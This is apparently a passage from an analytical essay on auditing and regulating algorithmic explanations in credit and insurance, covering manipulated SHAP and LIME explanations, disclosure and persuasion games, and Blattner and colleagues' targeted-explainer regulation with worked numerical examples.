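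The bank is more likely to report true decisions, because the examiner already knows some of them, but give false explanations. Checking the explanations can then take her more queries than they save. Suppose the bank claims that 95% of the people covered by an anchor get the same decision. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, she would need about 1,060 people from the region to estimate the true figure to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. If the model were sensitive to sex in 5% of pairs, she could find that out directly by testing about 90 random pairs. Estimating the anchor's figure to within 1 percentage point would take about 26,500 people, while detecting sensitivity in 1% of pairs would take about 460 pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that she should audit without explanations when a lie is likely. The gap would be smaller for an anchor without exceptions, since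 one person who gets a different decision would disprove it.

An examiner can easily check that a counterfactual would be approved by submitting the changed application to the bank. Checking that it is the nearest approved case is much harder. In the linear example, a bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could claim that the nearest approved case differs only in income. Income would have to rise by 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33 standard deviations, while the true nearest case is 1.4 away. Yadav and colleagues propose drawing random cases that are closer to the applicant than the bank's counterfactual and checking whether any are approved. About one draw in seven would find an approval with two features, but only about one in 800 would with 20 features and the same weight on income.

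*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests a detector for models that behave differently when explanation software queries them. On three datasets about credit and crime, the detector flagged all the manipulated models and no unmanipulated ones, provided that the alarm threshold was set correctly. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but for LIME it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because an unmanipulated model on one dataset scored almost as high as a manipulated model on another. An examiner who didn't know in advance which models were manipulated could easily choose a threshold outside that range. Carmichael and Scheirer also note that realistic applications for the test can be expensive to collect, and that they didn't consider a provider who manipulates explanations only occasionally.

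*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, which measures whether the features an explanation identifies as important are good predictors of the model's decisions. In the later test by Rawal and colleagues, AXE ranked the correct explanation first for all ten manipulated models, while one older measure failed on three of them and another on seven. AXE needs only the explanations and the model's decisions about real people, so a group of applicants could pool their letters and use it. It also works on SHAP attributions, which the framework of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg does not cover.

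But this was an easy test. It covered one known type of manipulation on three datasets, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, each naming a single feature. The models made their decisions about real people using only sex or race, so anyone who had those decisions and knew each person's sex or race could have spotted the discrimination by comparing groups, without any explanations. A harder test would use a model that relied only slightly on sex, along with many other features.

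### Who still needs the explanation?

The person who checks an explanation is often not the person who uses it. The refused applicant can't query the model, but a regulator can query it for her. For example, the regulator could pick 100 of the bank's counterfactual letters at random and resubmit each application with the change the bank recommended. If the bank's model approves all 100, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the letters are wrong. Applicants can then rely on the letters far more than before.

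The redundancy argument doesn't apply here. An applicant on £30,000 wouldn't learn from a comparison of approval rates for men and women that £45,000 would have been enough. The regulator could calculate that figure for every applicant herself, but it would be less work to let the bank do it and check a sample. She should choose the sample after the bank has sent the letters, so that it can't take extra care with the ones she will check.

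The check is much less useful in a dispute about discrimination. An explanation that the bank computed correctly but selected from many will pass the check, and even an exact explanation may reveal very little about a complex model. The regulator should therefore follow Bordt and colleagues' advice and test the decisions themselves. She also shouldn't rely on the bank's explanations to find faults she hasn't thought of, because the bank would prefer explanations that don't show them. If she has enough access to check the bank's SHAP values, she can run SHAP herself with different reference data and investigate anything that looks suspicious.

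## What does game theory predict when the provider chooses what to disclose?

An examiner who can query the bank's model does best to test its decisions directly, but most recipients see only what the bank shows them, so they have to consider why the bank chose to show it. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually with a seller and a buyer instead of a bank and an applicant. They look for an equilibrium, in which the bank discloses whatever serves it best given how the recipient will interpret it, and the recipient interprets it correctly given how the bank decides what to disclose.

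### Silence as bad news

Suppose an examiner asks every bank what percentage of its SHAP attributions falls on features other than postcode. We call this the harmless share and assume every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each bank knows its own share and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie.

If no bank published, the examiner would assume a share of 50 for all of them, so every bank above 50 would gain by publishing. The banks that had not published would then average 25, so a bank at 40 would gain by publishing too. The average of the remaining banks would fall to 12.5 or below, and the process would continue until only a bank at zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, were among the first to describe it.

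In Milgrom's version, a salesman has data about his product and may conceal any of it but not misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

The same reasoning would work on a bank that chooses among explanations, as long as the examiner knew what it had to choose from. In the earlier invented example, a fair model yields a clean explanation 90% of the time and a discriminatory one does so 30% of the time. A clean explanation therefore multiplies the odds of fairness by 3, and an unclean one divides them by 7. Suppose the examiner knows that the bank ran exactly five methods, and it sends her one clean result. If she is extremely sceptical, she assumes the other four were unclean. If the five results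 are independent, the likelihood ratio is then $3/7^4$, or about 800 to 1 in favour of discrimination. A bank with two clean explanations would much rather show both, and likewise a bank with three, four or five would rather show them all. Five clean results give a ratio of $3^5$, or 243 to 1 in favour of fairness, and a fair model would produce them 59% of the time.

But nobody can list every combination of method, settings and reference data. When the bank shows a clean SHAP chart that compares the applicant with her own district, the examiner can't tell whether it also ran the comparison with all applicants and hid the result. Unravelling also requires agreement on what counts as good news, and an explanation that makes sex look less important may make age look more important. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Martini (2018) in which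 unravelling fails when information has several dimensions.

### When the provider may have nothing to disclose

Unravelling stops early if the examiner is unsure whether the bank has the information. Haghtalab and colleagues credit this result to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988).

Suppose only half the banks have calculated their harmless share. The other half have nothing to publish, and their shares average 50, so silence is a weaker sign of a low share. In equilibrium, banks that know their share publish it if it is above about 41 and stay silent if it is below. The threshold is about 41 because that is the average share of all the silent banks. For every 500 banks that never did the calculation, with an average of 50, about 207 did it and got a figure below 41, with an average of about 21. A bank at exactly 41 therefore gains nothing by publishing, and a bank at 10 is treated as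 if it had 41.

If 90% of banks have the figure, the cutoff falls to 24. The examiner learns more when a bank can less plausibly claim ignorance. With explanations, a bank can claim it fairly plausibly, because it might never have run a particular method, or might have bought its model from a company that didn't.

In this model, a bank has no reason to avoid running an analysis that could embarrass it, because it can run the analysis privately and withhold a bad result. Any reason to avoid the analysis comes from outside the model. For example, a court could later order the bank to hand over its records.

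### How people read silence

These results assume that recipients reason correctly about what they don't see. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game where a sender with private information chose what to disclose to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

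Suppose every bank has calculated its harmless share, but the examiner trusts silent banks too much and treats each as if its share were 40. Every bank below 40 then stays silent, and these banks average 20, so her estimate is 20 points too high. If she later learned the true figures, she would lower her estimate to 20, banks between 20 and 40 would start publishing, and those still silent would average 10. Repeated feedback would produce the unravelling that, in theory, she would work out by reasoning alone.

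A refused applicant gets no such feedback, since she may apply for only a few loans in her life and never learns what the bank left out. An examiner who deals with many banks might do better, but only if she sometimes finds out what they withheld. A VoxEU column that cites this experiment argues that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". The experiment didn't involve algorithmic explanations, and it may be harder to notice that a bank has withheld one of these, because an applicant who receives one explanation may not realise that others exist.

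### The best of several explanations

Milgrom also considered a salesman who can report only some of his data, and found that he reports the most favourable. A bank that sends each applicant one explanation is in this position. If it runs $k$ independent explanations and shows a clean one whenever it has one, the likelihood ratio of a clean explanation is

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^k}{1 - 0.7^k}$$

and a failure to produce one favours discrimination by $0.7^k/0.1^k = 7^k$ to 1. The table assumes that the examiner knows $k$ and starts at even odds.

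| Explanations tried | Fair model yields a clean one | Discriminatory model yields a clean one | Likelihood ratio of a clean one | Examiner's confidence in fairness after a clean one | Odds of discrimination if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 | 66% | 49 to 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.52 | 60% | 343 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% | 16,807 to 1 |
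| 10 | nearly 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% | 282 million to 1 |

As the number of attempts grows, the examiner learns less from a clean explanation and more from the lack of one. With five attempts, a bank that can't produce a clean explanation almost certainly has a discriminatory model. But only 17% of discriminatory models fail in this way, and the examiner learns little about the rest. Fair banks also suffer. After seeing a clean explanation, the examiner is 75% confident that the model is fair if the bank had one attempt, but only 55% confident if it had five.

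The examiner rarely knows how many explanations the bank tried. If she thinks one attempt and ten attempts are equally likely, whether or not the model discriminates, the ratio is about 1.5. But a bank whose model discriminates has more reason to keep trying. If fair banks try once and discriminatory banks try up to ten times, the ratio is 0.9/0.97, or about 0.93, and a clean explanation counts slightly against the bank.

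### Correlated explanations

The figure of 16,807 to 1 holds only if the five explanations are independent, which is unlikely when they describe the same model. A simple way to add correlation is to suppose that, with some probability, all five give the same result, as if the bank had run only one, and that otherwise they are independent.

| How the five explanations are related | Likelihood ratio of a clean one | Odds of discrimination if there is none |
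|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 1.20 | 16,807 to 1 |
| 10% chance that all five coincide | 1.27 | 22 to 1 |
| 50% chance that all five coincide | 1.68 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Always coincide | 3 | 7 to 1 |
| Coincide for discriminatory models, independent for fair ones | 3.33 | 70,000 to 1 |
| Coincide for fair models, independent for discriminatory ones | 1.08 | 1.7 to 1 |

If the five explanation methods are even slightly correlated, failure to produce a clean explanation is much weaker evidence that the model is unfair. With a 10% chance that all five methods give the same result, a fair model fails to yield a clean explanation about 1% of the time, instead of once in 100,000. When a fair model does fail, it is nearly always because every method flags the same harmless feature. An examiner who treated the five failures as independent would be far too confident that the model is unfair.

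Correlation between explanations also limits what the bank can gain. If there is a 50% chance that all its explanations coincide, the ratio never falls below 1.46, no matter how many it tries.

The last two rows show that it matters which models have correlated explanations. If a discriminatory model relies so heavily on postcode that every method shows it, extra attempts help only fair banks, and a clean explanation chosen from five is slightly better evidence of fairness than one chosen at random. The opposite could happen if a discriminatory model spreads its use of ethnicity over many weak stand-ins, because methods might disagree about which ones matter and the bank could pick a method that shows none of them. Blatant discrimination is probably closer to the first case and subtle discrimination to the second, so selection probably does most to hide subtle discrimination, which was already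 hard to see.

### Can selected evidence be better than random evidence?

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare the highest results picked from a larger sample with the same number of random results. They show that selection can make the data more or less informative, depending on how the data are distributed. When the noise follows a bell curve, selection helps a reader who knows the results were selected.

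In the earlier example, a bank ran LIME 20 times and reported the run that made postcode look least important. The coefficient averaged −3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the reported run gave about −1.1. An examiner who knows that the bank picked the best of 20 runs can subtract the expected bias of 1.87 points. Her estimate is then more precise than one honestly reported run, with a standard deviation of about 0.53 instead of 1, because the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve varies less than a single draw. The average of all 20 runs would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.22. But if she thinks the bank made only five runs, she subtracts 1.16 points and her estimate is off by 0.7 on average.

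Yes-or-no explanations can behave the same way if the standard for a clean one is strict. Suppose that under a stricter standard, only 40% of explanations of fair models and 5% of explanations of discriminatory models are clean. The table shows how often an examiner who starts at even odds is right if she calls a model fair whenever the bank produces a clean explanation.

| Explanations tried | Lenient standard (90% and 30%) | Strict standard (40% and 5%) |
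|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 58% | 85% |
| 10 | 51% | 80% |

Under the strict standard, a fair model often fails by bad luck when only one explanation is allowed, and more attempts correct this faster than they help discriminatory models. Under the lenient standard, nearly all fair models pass on the first attempt, so further attempts mainly help discriminatory models.

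Haghtalab and colleagues are more pessimistic about selection because they compare it with what an honest sender could have done. In their model, a sender has many true but noisy pieces of evidence, which they call anecdotes, and shows the receiver one. Both want the receiver's action to suit the facts, but the sender prefers a somewhat higher or lower action than the receiver does. The sender shows an anecdote close to the most extreme, although she very likely has another that would reveal the truth almost perfectly. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the sender doesn't shift the receiver's beliefs on average, but both are worse off because the receiver's estimate is less precise.

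Haghtalab and colleagues also find that a receiver may learn more from a poorly informed sender who shares her preferences than from an expert who doesn't. This happens when extreme anecdotes are fairly common. If explanations behave like such anecdotes, an applicant might learn more from a charity with one rough estimate of the bank's model than from a bank with thousands of counterfactuals to choose from.

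### If the provider can say anything

All the models so far assume that the bank's disclosures are true. An applicant usually can't check SHAP values, so the bank's explanation may be closer to what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides' interests are close enough, though only in a coarse form.

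Suppose a company sells skin-cancer software to a hospital. The software's reliability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The hospital wants its reliance on the software to match that value, but the company wants reliance to be 10 points higher. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would always add 10 points and the hospital would discount the claim. But it can credibly say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. The hospital then sets its reliance at 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true value is 30, the company would like 40, which is 25 points from either, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Below 30 it prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

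With a gap of 10 points, the company can credibly send at most two different messages. If it wanted reliance to be at least 25 points too high, the hospital would learn nothing from anything the company said.

In a dispute about discrimination, the bank wants the applicant to think the model is fair, whether or not it is. An explanation she can't check would then not be credible, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. Disclosure models are therefore the better guide only where someone can check that the explanation is genuine or the bank fears the penalty for a false one. An applicant who wants advice is better off, because a bank that wants her as a customer has some interest in telling her what would get her the loan.

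### Persuasion with an announced method

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a way of producing evidence before seeing what it will show. The receiver knows exactly how the sender produces the evidence, and the sender reports the result, whatever it is.

Suppose the examiner thinks that 30% of models like the bank's are fair, and she will close her investigation if she becomes at least 50% confident that the bank's model is fair. If the bank revealed everything, she would close it 30% of the time. The bank can double that by announcing an explanation method that gives a clean explanation for every fair model and for 3 in 7 discriminatory ones. A clean explanation then appears in 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those models are fair, so she closes the investigation whenever she sees one. She knows that the other half are discriminatory,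 but the bank has designed the method to make her just confident enough to close.

A bank that can commit wants its explanations to have the lowest likelihood ratio that will still persuade the examiner, which here is 7/3. Selecting explanations afterwards can take away this advantage. With one attempt and the usual figures of 90% and 30%, a clean explanation has a ratio of 3 and raises the examiner's confidence to 56%, so she closes the case 48% of the time. If she knows that the bank makes two attempts, a clean explanation raises her confidence only to 45%, so she never closes the case. The bank would be better off if it could prove that it tried only once.

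Haghtalab and colleagues find that a sender who can commit reports the most informative anecdote, whereas the bank in the example chooses a half-informative method because it has a different goal. Their sender wants the receiver's action to follow the facts, apart from a fixed shift. The receiver accounts for that shift, so the sender gains only from precision. The bank gains only if the examiner's confidence passes 50%, so it prefers to group some bad models with the good ones.

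### Persuasion by interpretation

Sometimes both sides already know the facts, and the persuader only offers a way to interpret them. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's (2021) model, the persuader proposes an interpretation after seeing the data, and the receiver adopts it if it fits the data better than her own interpretation. A post-hoc explanation is similar, since the applicant already knows the decision and the bank tells her how to understand it.

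Suppose an examiner sees that a branch refused 8 of 10 women in spring and 2 of 10 in autumn. She had assumed a steady refusal rate of 50%, under which this exact pattern has a probability of about 0.2%. The bank says a faulty rule caused the spring refusals, and that fixing it over the summer cut the refusal rate from 80% to 20%. Under this explanation, the pattern has a probability of about 9%, 47 times as high, so she accepts the explanation and concludes that the branch now treats women well.

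The story may be true, but the bank wrote it to fit the facts and could have written one for almost any facts. The receiver in this model judges the story by how well it fits the facts and doesn't discount it for the bank's self-interest. A fully sceptical examiner would also consider how likely the story was before she saw the figures. For example, she could ask for dated records of the rule change.

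### Games about counterfactuals

Most game-theoretic models developed specifically for algorithmic explanations assume that the provider tells the truth, but they differ in what it must be truthful about.

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and truthfully tells her that €100,000 would have been enough. She would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man. When at least two minimal changes would each have reversed the decision, the bank can hide a biased feature by mentioning only a change that doesn't involve it. Asher and colleagues call an explanation fair and adequate only if it clears up what puzzled the applicant and exposes any such bias.

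They then ask how long it would take her to get this explanation from an uncooperative bank under three sets of rules, all of which require truthful answers.

- In a restriction game, she can only ask for another explanation, and the bank picks which one. In the worst case the time needed grows exponentially.
- In a forcing game, she can name the features to change and the bank has to tell her the result. Finding the full explanation is still a hard search problem, of a kind for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.
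- In a challenge game, she can claim that certain facts about her should have been enough, such as her salary, and the bank has to correct the claim or say what is missing. The number of moves grows only in proportion to the length of the full explanation.

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them, and a bank in the restriction game could disclose the revealing one last. The forcing game is easier than the complexity result suggests if the applicant already suspects a particular feature. For example, she can learn from one answer whether changing only her sex would have reversed the bank's refusal. The search is hard when she doesn't know what to ask, which was also when attributions helped developers least. The challenge game is fast because its rules require the bank to cooperate, so someone has to enforce them.

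### Steering people with advice

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) applies Bayesian persuasion to advice for people who want a better decision. A bank, for example, keeps its scoring rule secret but recommends an action, such as paying off debt. Before training the model, the bank commits to a policy for which action to recommend under each possible rule. The applicant knows this policy, updates her beliefs about the rule when she receives the recommendation, and follows it only if it seems worthwhile.

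Suppose a loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, paying off her debts would cost her £400 in money and effort, and there is a 30% chance that paying them off would get her the loan. The bank would like her to pay them off whether or not she would then get the loan. With no advice, her expected gain of £300 is less than the cost, so she does nothing. If the bank revealed its rule, she would pay off her debts only in the 30% of cases where doing so would get her the loan.

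The bank does best by recommending repayment whenever it would work and in 64% of the cases where it wouldn't. It therefore recommends repayment 75% of the time. Its advice works 30 times out of 75, or 40% of the time, which is just enough to make the £400 worth spending.

Harris and colleagues report that neither side is ever worse off in expectation and that the bank can be much better off. For the applicant, this guarantee can hold only relative to getting no information. In the example, her expected gain is zero with or without the bank's advice, but it would be £180 if the bank revealed its rule. Although the bank is honest about its policy, 60% of its recommendations to repay don't lead to a loan, so an applicant who takes "pay off your debts" as a promise of a loan would be misled.

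In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) look for explanations that never lead people to harm themselves in this way. Their main example is car insurance, where a lower predicted risk means a lower premium. Suppose a customer sees a surrogate model's prediction that a tracking device would cut her premium by £300. She buys one for £200, but the insurer's real model cuts the premium by only £100, so she loses £100.

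If $g$ is the real model, $f$ the surrogate, $x_0$ her present situation and $x$ any change that would really lower her predicted risk, Vo and colleagues prove that the surrogate can be safe for every customer only if

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x)$$

The surrogate must never exaggerate the benefit of such a change. If it does, a customer facing some set of costs would act on it and lose. The paper notes that LIME and SHAP don't satisfy this condition by design.

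They propose that the insurer instead recommend a specific change and state the premium the real model would then give. A counterfactual explanation does this if it includes the new score. The customer can compare the saving with her cost of making the change and ignore the advice if it isn't worth following. Under this rule, the bank in the previous example couldn't make useless recommendations, because it would have to state the true result of each one.

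The guarantee requires the insurer to state the true prediction and honour it later, and it assumes that she either follows the recommendation or changes nothing. Even then, Vo and colleagues' condition only stops the insurer from making her worse off, and the insurer can still steer her away from the best option. If the device cost £190 and saved £200, she would gain £10 by buying it. Parking in a garage might cost £20 and save £150, a gain of £130, but an insurer that wants her driving data could recommend only the device.

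### Naive and sophisticated readers

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study software that picks a few facts from a long file to show a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager. A sophisticated reader takes into account why the software picked those facts, and a naive reader takes them at face value. The facts are always true, and in the main model the designer and the reader want the same thing.

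In an example from Guo and Spiess, a file contains the answers to two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the software may show only one. It shows the first answer when the two match and the second when they differ. A sophisticated reader who knows this rule can work out both answers from the one shown, while a naive reader still has to guess the other. Guo and Spiess show that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally hard, even if the software can show only one answer.

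A simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each with 44 characteristics including price, also tested simpler rules. Choosing which features to show for each home individually worked much better for a naive reader than showing the same features every time. Ten well-chosen features even gave her a more accurate picture than all 43 features other than price, because she sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the rest.

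This is a strong cooperative case for selection. But the software knows the true answer when it chooses what to show, and Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other interests could deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts. For example, if a bank shows a clean explanation chosen from five, a naive reader who started at even odds ends up 75% confident that the model is fair, when 55% would be right.

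### Deterring false explanations

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, drop the assumption that explanations are true. In their model, one party proposes an action and explains it, and another checks some of the claims at random. A proposer with something to hide gains $V$ if the other side accepts a false explanation and loses $L$ if a check exposes it. Lying doesn't pay if the probability of detection $p$ satisfies

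$$p\,(V + L) \ge V + C_{\text{true}} - C_{\text{false}}$$

where the last two terms are the costs of producing a true and a false explanation. (The paper prints these two costs the other way round, which doesn't follow from the payoffs it gives.) If the costs are equal and a bank would gain £1 million from a false explanation but lose £4 million if caught, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

They also ran a simulation in which one language model acted as a trader and another as a risk manager. In borderline cases, approvals fell sharply when the trader gave no claims that the risk manager could check. But under the simulation's rules, the risk manager had to reject most such proposals, so this result largely followed from the rules. It doesn't show that recipients without such rules would become sceptical when a provider withholds information, and Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests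 that many people wouldn't.

The inequality is more useful for showing which practices audits can deter. An examiner who reruns SHAP on a sample of letters has a good chance of catching invented numbers, so a large enough penalty would stop a bank from inventing them. But an explanation that the bank picked from five genuine ones would pass this check, so no penalty for false explanations would stop the bank from picking among them.

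## What changes when the regulator chooses what must be explained?

A regulator could stop a bank from picking the most flattering of several genuine explanations by choosing what the bank must explain. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make the main formal case for this approach in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They argue that a regulator who can't understand a bank's whole model can often do better by setting rules for a short description of it than by banning complicated models.

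They presented an extended abstract at an economics and computation conference in 2022 and revised the paper in May 2024. It is still a working paper, which Nelson's page at Chicago Booth lists as "Reject and Resubmit" at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

### A rule about the description

The game has two players, a regulator and a lender, and two moves:

1. The regulator names a few features and decides how the lender's scores may depend on them in a simple description of the model.
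2. The lender trains any model it likes, however complicated, as long as the description satisfies the rule.

The description is a linear regression of the model's scores on the named features, so it is a kind of global surrogate. Many models have the same description, and the lender can choose any of them.

In the main version of the game, the lender only wants accurate predictions. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also cares about something else, such as the gap in scores between two groups. She knows how the features relate to repayment in the population, but she can't examine the full model, either because it has thousands of parameters, too many for her to take in, or because the lender doesn't have to show it to her.

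The paper's first result, Proposition 1, is that the lender will choose the model

$$\hat f(x) = x_S^{\top}\beta^P + r^A(x)$$

where $x_S$ are the named features and $\beta^P$ are the weights the regulator wants them to have. The remainder $r^A(x)$ is whatever a regression on those features leaves out of the lender's favourite model. So the regulator controls the explained part and the lender keeps the rest. This happens because the remainder is uncorrelated with the named features, which means that the lender's squared error splits into two separate sums. An order about the explained part gives the lender no reason to change the rest.

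Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have had a career break. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the applicants have a degree, 30% have had a break, and the two are unrelated.

| Manager's favourite model | No break | Break | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 50 | 30 | 44 |
| Degree | 80 | 50 | 71 |
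| Average | 65 | 40 | |

If the company asks only how scores depend on having a degree, it sees an average of 44 for people without one and 71 for people with one. It might think the manager overrates degrees and order him to make the averages 50 and 65. He would then add 6 points to everyone without a degree and take 6 from everyone with one. A career break would still lower scores by 20 points for people without a degree and 30 points for graduates, because the order didn't cover breaks.

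### Choosing what to ask about

Now suppose the company's real worry is that women score lower than men. Men and women apply in equal numbers and are equally likely to have a degree, but half the women and only a tenth of the men have had a career break. A break lowers a score by 25 points on average, so women score 10 points lower.

A company that dislikes this gap in effect wants to give extra points to people whose features are more common among women. Suppose it dislikes the gap enough to want a break to cost 10 points on average instead of 25. Its ideal model is then:

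| Company's ideal model | No break | Break | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 45.5 | 40.5 | 44 |
| Degree | 75.5 | 60.5 | 71 |
| Average | 60.5 | 50.5 | |

Women would score 4 points lower under this model. But the averages by degree are still 44 and 71, so asking about degrees can't move the manager towards it. If the company instead orders that people without a break average 60.5 and people with a break average 50.5, he lowers the first group's scores by 4.5 points and raises the second group's by 10.5, which produces the company's ideal model.

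A regulator who wanted the most informative summary of the manager's model would have asked about degrees, since they account for more of the variation in his scores (a variance of 182, against 131 for breaks). The paper calls a description chosen in this way an "agnostic explainer", and says that many existing tools aim for it. A "targeted explainer" instead uses the features that best predict the difference between what the two sides want. If $f^A$ is the lender's ideal model and $f^P$ the regulator's, the best set of features is the one that minimises

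$$\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^A(x) - f^P(x) - x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]$$

When the regulator's concern is a gap between two groups, these are the features that best predict which group someone belongs to.

If the lender's records include sex and the rule can refer to it, sex itself is the best feature to name. The description is then the average score for men and the average score for women, which is very close to the direct comparison of outcomes that Bordt and colleagues recommend instead of explanations. The theorem is therefore less of a defence of SHAP or LIME than it might seem. The targeted explainer is a statistic chosen to answer one question, and it differs most from a plain comparison of groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

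### When a simple model is better

The obvious alternative is to allow only models that are simple enough to read. The regulator then controls the whole model, but loses whatever the excluded features could have predicted. Blattner and colleagues prove that she should allow complicated models if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^A - f^P - x_{S_2}^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^P - x_{S_1}^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]$$

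where $S_2$ are the features in the description and $S_1$ the features in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of her own ideal model that a simple model misses. She should allow complicated models when the disagreement is easier to describe than the model she wants.

In the hiring example, both sides are easy to calculate. The table gives the average squared distance between the company's ideal scores and the scores it would get.

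| Rule | Distance from the company's ideal |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47 |
| Any model, with a rule about degrees | 47 |
| Any model, with a rule about breaks | 0 |
| Only models that use nothing but degrees | 26 |
| Only models that use nothing but breaks | 188 |

The complicated model is clearly best if the regulator asks the right question, but if it asks the wrong one, the company would have been better off forcing the manager to ignore career breaks altogether. The distance is exactly zero only because the disagreement in this example depends on one feature, which real disagreements seldom do.

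Sometimes no regulation is needed. Suppose a hospital buys software from a vendor who trained it on patients with a different mix of ages and illnesses, and both want the true risk for every patient. A flexible model gives the hospital what it wants without any rule, provided the vendor had enough data on the kinds of patient the hospital treats. A simplicity requirement would create a conflict. A model barred from using heart conditions has to average over patients with and without them, and the right average for the vendor's patients differs from the right average for the hospital's.

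### The credit card study

Blattner and colleagues tested these rules on about 300,000 US credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the records, using 518 features, to predict whether someone would repay over the next two years. They measured the results on the remaining 20%, approving everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The regulator wanted accurate predictions and a small gap in average predictions between the white majority and ethnic minorities. The researchers had estimated minority status from names and addresses. Each description and each simple model used five features.

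These results are from the July 2023 version of the paper. Prediction error is mean squared error, and gaps are in percentage points in favour of the majority.

| Model | Prediction error | Gap in average prediction | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no rule | 0.0934 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Lender's choice, general explainer | 0.1025 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Lender's choice, targeted explainer | 0.1031 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
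| Five-feature model, lender's choice | 0.1103 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Five-feature model, regulator's choice | 0.1142 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Regulator's ideal model | 0.1077 | 0.9 | −2.3 |

The general explainer picked out features such as how often someone had fallen behind on debts. The targeted one included the person's average card limit and whether they had recently been paying off their balance in full. These features have more to do with access to credit and how people use it than with past trouble with debt.

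The paper's introduction states that a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point. But in the table, the simple models reduce it by 2.8 or 3.5 points, and 1.0 point is the gap that remains when the regulator picks the model. The simple models still did worse than either explainer on both accuracy and approvals, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin than the introduction implies.

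The near-zero approval gap makes the targeted explainer look better than it probably is. The regulator in the study cares about the gap in predictions, which was 4.0 points with the targeted explainer and 4.6 with the general one. Her ideal model would have reversed the approval gap, favouring minorities by 2.3 points, so a gap of zero is a by-product of the 85% threshold rather than her goal. Judging from the figures, she gives one unit of the prediction gap the same weight as about 0.31 units of squared error. By that standard, the general explainer takes her 57% of the way from having no rule to her ideal model, and the targeted one takes her 66%. The five-feature model of her choice is about as good for her as having no rule.

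The simple models were also weak baselines. A logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, much lower than either five-feature model and the same as the complicated model under the targeted rule. This suggests that a better readable model than a five-feature linear one was available. It doesn't prove that a readable model would have outperformed the complicated one, because a commercial score may be hard to interpret. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with ten and twenty features.

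The paper also considers a regulator who worries about defaults in a recession. Targeting the explainer at the conflict hardly helped here. The error in a recession fell from 0.178 with no rule to 0.156 with either explainer, because the features that predict default in a recession largely overlap with those that predict it in general. The paper describes complicated models with a suitable rule as better for both sides, but this depends on who chooses the simple model they are compared with. If the lender gives the recession a weight of 20%, as the paper assumes, its overall error is 0.131 under the targeted rule, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with its own simple model, so it would prefer its own simple model to the rule.

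The researchers used Proposition 1 to calculate what a lender would do, and no lenders took part in the study. It therefore measures how much the rules could achieve with real credit data if lenders behaved as the theory assumes.

### An honest description

All these results require the description to be true. Blattner and colleagues don't discuss a lender that misreports it, because in their game the rule applies directly to a regression fitted to the lender's actual scores for the actual population.

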